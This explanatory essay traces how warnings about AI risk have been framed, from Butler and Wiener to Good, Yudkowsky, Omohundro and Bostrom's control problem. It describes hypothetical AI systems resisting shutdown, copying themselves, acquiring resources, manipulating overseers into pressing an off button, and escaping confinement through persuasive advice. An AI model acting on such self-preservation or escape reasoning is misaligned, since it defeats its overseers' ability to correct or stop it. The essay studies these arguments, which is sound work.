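# How warnings about AI danger have been framed and reframed, from the control problem to regulation

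## What is being argued about, and what is a frame?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating, diagnosing or writing software. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, warned about such machines in 1863, long before anyone could build one. Mathematicians, philosophers, engineers, politicians and the heads of AI companies have since given their own warnings, but not all about the same danger. Two people who both say they are worried about AI may mean different things: a philosopher may fear a machine that escapes human control and wipes out humanity, while a civil-rights lawyer may fear ordinary software that matches the wrong man's face to a crime.

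When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down, the Associated Press headlined its report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). A newcomer to that debate needs to be able to separate the claims within a warning and to see how its wording leads readers to blame a particular cause and favour a particular remedy.

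### Three claims inside one warning

Warnings about AI often combine three claims. The harm claim is that AI could do severe damage, up to killing everyone. The research claim is that a particular line of technical work can prevent that damage. The government claim is that states should intervene with rules, inspections or a halt. People mistakenly treat each claim as implying the next.

The claim that AI could kill millions may be about terrorists, generals, or software with its own aims, and evidence for one version is often weak evidence for another. The scenarios that the Los Angeles Times collected in *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) include nuclear war, engineered disease and AI models that act without human authorisation. Only the last requires an AI that defies people. The article also cites a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that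 AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in command systems. RAND's researchers thought this could change if militaries included AI models in the chain of decision. In their bioweapon scenario, human attackers stayed in charge.

Some people reject the claim outright. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts extinction by AI in a long list of predicted catastrophes that never happened, alongside the population bomb and peak oil. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review with government backing, is more cautious. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the report found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous.

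Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nicholas Agar both accept that the danger is more than zero, but they disagree about whether to slow down. Christiano helped to invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks we can't yet rely on any of the available technical fixes, so he would probably slow down now. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, Agar argues that it is rational to assume people will solve the problem, and that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits. They differ about how large the harm is, but much of their disagreement comes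 from the research claim, since someone who expects a fix in time will see a slowdown as wasteful.

The claim about government also involves two separate questions, whether states *should* act and whether they *could*. Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* summarises the view of the financier George Soros, who thinks AI is dangerous and also virtually impossible to regulate, because the incentives to cheat are strong and rules would have to bind the whole world.

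People can also want regulation without believing that AI will wipe out humanity. Backers of the European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, suggested that discrimination was a greater threat than extinction, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects treating extinction risk as a global priority and calls for action on face recognition and faked images. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes the long-term threat seriously but still recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

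Keeping the claims separate guards against two common mistakes. A reader who suspects that companies want regulation for selfish reasons may conclude that the danger is invented, which doesn't follow. A reader who is convinced of the danger may accept any law with "AI safety" in its title without examining what it does.

### The vocabulary

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition and deliberately left open how anyone would build one, as Burden et al. (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. People disagree about how near it is. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to the Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which also reported new demands in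 Congress for a pause.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition includes outcomes that people survive. For example, Burden et al. describe a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over the running of companies and police forces, each pursuing a slightly wrong target, such as fewer *reported* crimes. People may well survive this, but little by little they lose most of their say over what happens next.

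The *control problem* is the question of how people could keep command of a machine more capable than they are. Bostrom treated it as a version of what economists call a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting somebody who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot check everything they do. *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, separates the familiar problem between a sponsor and the people hired to build the machine from the new problem between those people and the machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a mild form of the control problem is already here. Social media firms set algorithms to maximise clicks, and in his account the algorithms learn to make users more predictable instead of merely learning what they like.

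*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The usual illustration of failure is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden et al. define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or other entity, such as all of humanity. This definition leaves open whose values the system should follow, which matters because a system perfectly aligned with a fraudster would be very good at committing fraud. The scope of the word has also changed over the years.

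Alignment and control are easy to confuse. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, distinguished them in an essay of 30 November 2026. They wrote that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in *'Beyond our control'*, The Business Times). A program can also be under control without being aligned, for example if it is hostile but runs on a locked computer.

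*AI safety* has a broad sense and a narrow one. Broadly, it is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, and under it, work on biased hiring software or privacy counts as safety work. They also show that many people in the field say they accept the broad definition but talk as though it covered only catastrophes from future systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws a different distinction, limiting safety to *unintended* harm in settings without an attacker. Preventing a terrorist from getting a chatbot's help with a pathogen is AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but not under this one, so two officials can both promise "AI safety" and mean to prevent different harms.

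*AI ethics* is the research field that studies fairness, accountability and the harms AI does to people now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. The two may well be describing the same failure when a safety researcher finds that engineers gave the system the wrong objective and an ethics researcher sees a system that reproduces old inequities. The ethics researcher also asks whose interests the objective served.

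### Entman's four functions

Scholars of communication call such a description a frame. Many later writers start from Robert Entman's account in *Framing* (1993). Entman wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters using it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

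An invented case illustrates the four jobs. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website whether she can add ibuprofen for her back pain, and it tells her yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and two days later she is in hospital.

| Job of the frame | The case as a design fault | The case as corporate negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | The chatbot gives confident answers to questions it cannot handle | A company offered patients medical advice from a product it had not finished testing |
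| Name a cause | Training rewarded replies that users liked, and users like a clear yes | Managers launched early to beat a rival |
| Pass a moral judgement | A regrettable error by engineers who meant well | The managers put sales before patients, and they are to blame |
| Recommend a remedy | Retrain the model, test it on drug interactions, send such questions to a pharmacist | Compensation, a fine, and a law against untested medical chatbots |

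Both columns could be true, but the design account leaves out the launch date and the negligence account leaves out the training method. As a result, someone who has read only the design account will tend to look for better engineering, which is the research claim, while someone who has read only the negligence account will look for a regulator. A third writer could present the woman's case as a small example of misalignment, since the system pursued approval rather than her health, and could add that a far more capable system might do the same with more at stake.

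Wording of this kind can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another version described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Support for the certain option fell to 22 percent.

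That striking result comes from a case where the two wordings are arithmetically identical, whereas rival accounts of AI usually bring in different facts. A reader who changes her mind on hearing about the early launch may just be responding sensibly to new information. A survey about people with AIDS, which Entman also cites, is closer to the AI debate. A majority supported their rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, and that a reader with firm convictions may reject it.

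A frame need not do all four jobs, and what it omits can be as informative as what it includes. In May 2023 hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement defines a problem but names no cause, blames nobody, and barely recommends a remedy. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in development. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), executives of the major AI companies did not sign the letter, while Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement. People who build AI systems presumably find it easier to sign a statement that blames no one, though the wording alone can't show why anyone signed.

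The AI professionals interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used frames partly to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society. The study draws on 57 interviews, conducted in 2021 and 2023, and on large collections of newspaper articles and social media posts. The interviewees all spoke English and came from the attendee lists of online networking events, so the finding may not apply far beyond similar people. The study also borrows a term from sociology, the *framing contest*, for a dispute in which groups promote rival descriptions because each stands to gain from its own.

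Every description leaves something out, even an accurate one, so showing that a warning has a frame does not show that it is wrong.

### A timeline of the warnings

A *wave* is a period in which warnings about AI receive unusually wide attention. There have been three since 2014, with quieter stretches before and between them.

- 1863: Butler publishes "Darwin Among the Machines".
- 1950–65: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, pioneers of computing and its mathematics, write about machines that might outthink people.
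- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularises the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast.
- 2000–05: Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2012), and Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2014–15, first wave: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the press takes up the control problem.
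- 2018: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru publish a study of racial and gender bias in commercial face-analysis software, a landmark of AI ethics.
- 2023, second wave: the pause letter appears in March and the extinction statement in May.
- 2023–24: governments hold international summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.
- 2025: at the AI Action Summit in Paris, policymakers turn away from existential risk.
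- September 2026, third wave: Amodei calls for a slower pace, days after two former Anthropic safety researchers air their fears in public.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks for a US government power to halt development temporarily, and Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

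## Who warned about machines first, and what did they expect to go wrong?

Butler published his 1863 warning as a letter, signed "Cellarius", in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to steam engines and pocket watches. Several writers returned to the subject before 2000, but they did not all expect the same thing to go wrong.

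### Butler and Turing: machines as successors

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, except that people do the selecting, by copying and improving useful machines and abandoning useless ones. The watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. With each improvement, people gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

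Butler expected people to lose their standing by growing dependent on machines, without any revolt. People would keep improving machines because it suited them, and more and more of them would spend their lives tending the results, until humans were to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought the machines would treat us kindly, since they would need us to build and repair them. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

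Samuel Butler probably meant little of his warning about machines, the first to become well known. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and some critics thought he was mocking Darwin. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim. He had reason to stress the joke because he wanted to avoid giving offence. Later writers nevertheless cited the warning's conclusion in earnest.

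Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of the computer, mentioned *Erewhon* in one of two BBC radio talks in 1951. In the other, broadcast on 15 May, he said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with being overtaken by pigs or rats, but said the danger from machines was nearer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

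*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was the other talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme with a regular panel of academics. Turing said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would soon outstrip people. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, but he did not explain how they would gain it or why they would seek it.

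Historians disagree about Turing's tone. Gonçalves (2023) argues in *Irony with a Point* that the broadcasts were satire against intellectuals who clung to their power. Turing hoped machines would turn these intellectuals into ordinary people. On this reading, he sincerely believed that such machines were possible and made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, but he was not chiefly raising an alarm.

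### Wiener against Samuel, 1960

The first full debate took place in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular reassurance that machines can produce only what people have put into them and must therefore always remain under human control.

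Wiener's main evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in wins, so its programmer could not foresee the strategy it would develop. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

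Wiener also warned that machines might work too fast for people to understand them in time, even if people could always understand them eventually. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

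The last part of Wiener's argument was about the machine's goal, which he compared to wishes that magic grants literally in folk tales. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it keeps going until he nearly drowns. Wiener's modern example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

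This mechanism requires no malice, and Wiener said it does not require superhuman intelligence either. The machine only has to be fast, hard to stop and wrongly instructed. In his second argument, the danger comes from the machine having something like goals of its own. We want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He gave the example of a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master.

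Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the company's checkers program, replied four months later. In the central passage, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces in part, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He wrote that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel allowed that a program might one day revise its own rules, or that a machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

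Samuel's reply is a good answer to Wiener's passage about slaves, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even support Wiener's case, because a machine instructed to win a war game could derive the intention to give up the cities while following its programmer's rules at every step. Samuel did not say what should happen when the instruction is wrong and there is little time to correct it.

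Wiener left gaps too. He told people to be sure of a machine's purpose but gave no way to check it. He also overstated what the checkers example shows, since a programmer who loses to his own program can still switch it off. And he gave little reason to think that people would build fast, irrevocable machines with no way to stop them, although his nuclear example makes this easy to imagine.

Samuel and Wiener did not persuade each other. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts for a commentary on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. Yet in the same drafts he endorsed a remark from one of Wiener's earlier papers, that the danger in machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than an independent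 will. Wiener's argument about purposes starts from much the same idea, so the two men agreed more than Samuel believed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought the reassurance Wiener attacked had "begun to wear thin". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) pointed out that computers had already found some proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of. One proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

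In the same essay, Good sketched a path to much more intelligent machines. He expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, engineers could then probably match a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They could teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

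Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its famous form, which runs as follows once the unstated steps are filled in:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. If people designed the first one, it could design something better than itself.
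4. The successor would be a better designer still, and could improve on itself in turn.
5. *Each round would bring a large enough gain, soon enough, for progress to accelerate instead of levelling off.*
6. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion depends on the fifth step, but Good did not argue for it in that paragraph. He wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points on some scale, the second by 5, the third by 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than the one before, as steps 3 and 4 require, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each redesign instead adds 10 percent to the ability of the last machine, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as able as the first machine. Even then, growth is explosive only if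 the redesigns don't take longer and longer. We can't tell from the definition of ultraintelligence which case we are in.

Good partly anticipated the difficulty in 1962, when he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He called it "odds on" that there is none. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial mind would make slow progress on them. Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument in *The Singularity*, a later philosophical analysis. Yudkowsky takes the explosion seriously but treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

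Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is close to circular, because people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about controlling it. Quotations sometimes omit the condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does, which makes the passage read as a simple promise.

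Good was mostly hopeful in these years. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In 1962 he worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the United Nations. He later changed his mind. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover.

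### Weizenbaum, Vinge and Joy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about what people would do with quite stupid machines. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed developing the idea into automated treatment.

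Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people were handing over judgement to machines that could only calculate. He cited the secret American bombing of Cambodia, during which the military's computers turned true strike reports into false ones, and officials relied on the output. He concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. Better engineering does not obviously help, because people will defer even more readily to a machine that is usually right.

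Vernor Vinge returned to Good's inference in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted there that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Burden et al. recount that he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result if the singularity could not be prevented or confined.

Vinge doubted that either confinement or a ban would work. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house who can only send messages to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought a ban would fail because the advantage of having such a machine is so great that a law in one country would only ensure that somebody else built it first. Turing had not explained how a machine might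 gain control. Vinge suggested that it could do so through the people who take its advice, but he still assumed that it would want to get out.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building with individual molecules) and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that these technologies might let small groups with the right knowledge cause mass destruction without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need. He called for "relinquishment", in which scientists would give up some lines of research altogether.

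John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technology forward while leaving out the society around it. Genetically modified food, they argued, had looked unstoppable until public protest forced companies such as Monsanto to retreat. They also argued that useful nanotechnology was still a long way off, and that a forecast based on computing power alone would mislead because robots lacked the social life through which people learn to speak, reason and acquire common sense.

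Brown and Duguid were right that forecasts of this kind tend to ignore protest, markets and law. But their reply depends on society having time to react. Shoppers could refuse genetically modified food because it arrived over several years and they could see it on the shelf. Wiener argued that a machine might act before anyone knew there was something to stop, and examples of slow technologies are weak evidence about that risk.

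### Why no research field followed

Between them, these authors had described most of the problem by 2000, yet almost nobody worked on it for a living.

| Author | Occupation | Where the warning appeared | What he recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Sheep farmer and writer | Letter to a newspaper | Destroy all machines (in jest) |
| Turing | Mathematician | BBC radio | Nothing specific |
| Wiener | Mathematician | *Science* | Be sure of the purpose before starting the machine |
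| Good | Statistician | A volume of surveys on computing | Build the machine early; study the brain in order to do so |
| Weizenbaum | Computer scientist | A book for general readers | Keep computers out of work that needs wisdom |
| Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | A NASA-sponsored symposium on science and engineering in the "era of cyberspace" | Use computers to amplify human minds |
| Joy | Software engineer | *Wired* | Give up some lines of research |

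Most of them wrote about this as a sideline to another career, and few of these outlets would have led a graduate student to a thesis topic. Good complained in his 1965 paper that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The association with science fiction hurt the subject's reputation. As late as the 2000s, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden et al. note.

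The people best placed to research the danger were often hostile to the warnings. Samuel, who had built the leading example of a learning machine, thought the fear was confused. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review.

The machines of the time gave little cause for urgency. By Wiener's account, the best programs in 1960 played a fair amateur game of chess and were clumsy at finishing off a won game of checkers. Nobody could run an experiment on an ultraintelligent machine. I don't think this explains everything, though, because Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose arises even in a bottle factory, and mathematicians could have studied it on paper. The institutes devoted to the subject that appeared after 2000 began with largely theoretical work and did not wait for better machines.

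The lack of a research programme probably mattered more. Accepting Butler's, Weizenbaum's or Joy's conclusion meant stopping something, while accepting Good's meant building the machine. Wiener came closest to posing a research question when he asked how to tell whether the purpose in the machine is the one we want, but he did not break it into smaller problems that a colleague could try to solve.

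## How did the control problem become a research field called alignment?

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, tried to break Wiener's question into problems that people could work on. He had founded the Singularity Institute with two colleagues the year before, officially to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Researchers have renamed the problem several times since, and each new name attracted different people and left out part of the old question.

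### Friendly AI, 2001

Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told a mailing list of futurists that a planned "small subpaper" had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it belonged to. In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he called an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out relying on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, arguing that such tricks fail in the long run, and said designers should assume that nobody can restrain it by force.

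The remaining task is to get the machine's goals right. Yudkowsky considered a sceptic who imagines an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it. He replied that everyone in the sceptic's audience can tell this is unfriendly, so people already have the necessary judgement, and the task is to build an AI that fully understands it. The reply is incomplete, because a machine might understand what people would object to and still have no reason to avoid it. Most of the document is therefore about designing goal systems.

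Yudkowsky had little interest in government. In the table of contents he put a minus sign beside both regulation and Joy's remedy of relinquishment, and a plus sign beside "selective support". He later proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", wherever people's wishes converge. Burden et al. point out that he did not settle how much agreement would be enough.

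Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" turned a warning into a list of design questions, but the name was poorly suited to winning over engineers. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) explained the term by contrast with the villains of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and Yudkowsky had to add that he did not mean copying the human instinct for friendship.

### Why different goals lead to the same intermediate goals

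A reader of Yudkowsky could still ask why a machine with a harmless goal would be dangerous at all. Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, gave the best-known answer in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. The argument about the off switch goes like this:

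1. The robot picks whichever available action it predicts will lead to the most success at chess.
2. It predicts that if its owner turns it off tonight, it will play no more chess.
3. It finds an action that would prevent this, such as copying itself to another computer.
4. Its goal contains nothing about the owner's wishes, so nothing counts against that action.
5. It therefore takes the action.

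The same reasoning applies to a robot that makes paperclips or proves theorems instead of playing chess, provided that it has to be running to succeed. Such robots would also have reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with almost any task, and to keep their goals from being changed, because a chess robot that lets someone reprogram it to play draughts can expect to play less chess. Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for this tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones.

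Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* summarises Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* as the idea that an artificial agent's intelligence and final goals are independent of each other. The thesis is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that chess is not worth a fight with its owner. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, and a machine can be very skilled at planning for a silly purpose.

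The argument angered some people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) summarized the argument as claiming that, for goal-seeking systems, the goal will always justify the means. That fairly describes the fourth step, which fails if designers have managed to make a system give weight to things other than its goal.

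Burden et al. report a more precise objection from Ben Garfinkel. Most possible ways to arrange an aeroplane's windows leave at least one of them open, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because engineers choose the one arrangement that works. Likewise, even if most possible goals would lead a machine to resist its owner, the goals engineers actually choose may not. If progress is gradual, developers will also see bad behaviour in weak systems and correct it before they build strong ones. Burden et al. answer that the ability to *hide* such behaviour might arrive suddenly.

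Garfinkel's point is a good reason to doubt any confident prediction of disaster. It is a weaker argument against research, because aircraft engineers know how to shut a window, but nobody had shown how to build a capable goal-seeking system that would reliably let people turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute found that even a simple version of this problem is hard. Suppose a system expects a score of 10 for doing its job normally, and its programmers must decide what score it gets if someone presses the off button.

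- If shutdown scores 0, the system does better by blocking the button.
- If shutdown scores 20, the system does better by provoking people into pressing it.
- If shutdown scores 10, the system seems to have no reason to care. But now consider a reckless plan with a one-in-ten chance of scoring 100 and a nine-in-ten chance of scoring −50. Without a button the plan averages −35, so the system rejects it. With a button, the system can get itself shut down whenever the plan goes badly and collect 10 instead, which raises the average to 19. It now prefers the reckless plan to its ordinary work.

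The numbers are invented, but the three cases follow the result as Burden et al. describe it. Researchers call the missing property *corrigibility*, meaning that a system's overseers can easily correct it. A mathematician who disliked this result could look for a better scoring rule, whereas Butler's readers could only agree or disagree with him.

The argument assumes that an advanced AI will act to maximise some score. It isn't obvious that people behave that way, and Burden et al. think it is an open question whether highly capable machines will.

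### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

Few established AI researchers took part in any of this. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI asked for an assessment of "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future, according to the brief reproduced in its *Report from the Panel Chairs*. The panel's 25 members, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included some of the best-known researchers in machine learning and robotics. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering.

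In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The panel members who had studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. Other members discussed privacy, liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and malicious software that could learn about its victims.

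In their interim report, the two chairs gave little argument for this confidence beyond the slow progress of the field, whose own members found its pace "somewhat disappointing". They did not address Omohundro's reasoning or the weak step in Good's. The panel rejected the prophecy but accepted a version of the research question once someone had stated it without the prophecy. It agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the full range of behaviours of complex systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes", which is close to what Wiener had asked for in 1960.

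### The control problem, 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made "the control problem" the usual name. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he had written of giving a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations". "Control" is broader because it also covers locks, monitoring and off switches, and it doesn't suggest that anyone expects a machine to be friendly.

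Bostrom was especially good at showing why obvious fixes fail. Suppose someone asks an AI system for exactly a million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, instead of as many paperclips as possible. The system makes a million, but it can never be certain of its count. Every recount slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

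The book brought these arguments to a wide audience, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. But researchers who wanted to work on the control problem had to start by imagining a machine that could outwit everyone, and by definition such a machine would defeat most of the defences they could propose. They also had no superintelligence to experiment on. Burden et al. describe many of the challenges from this period as seemingly intractable.

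### Puerto Rico and the open letter, 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with the people who had been warning about AI. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), economists discussed jobs and lawyers discussed liability. Only one session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", addressed whether friendly AI was possible. Bostrom and Musk spoke in that session, and Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the panel.

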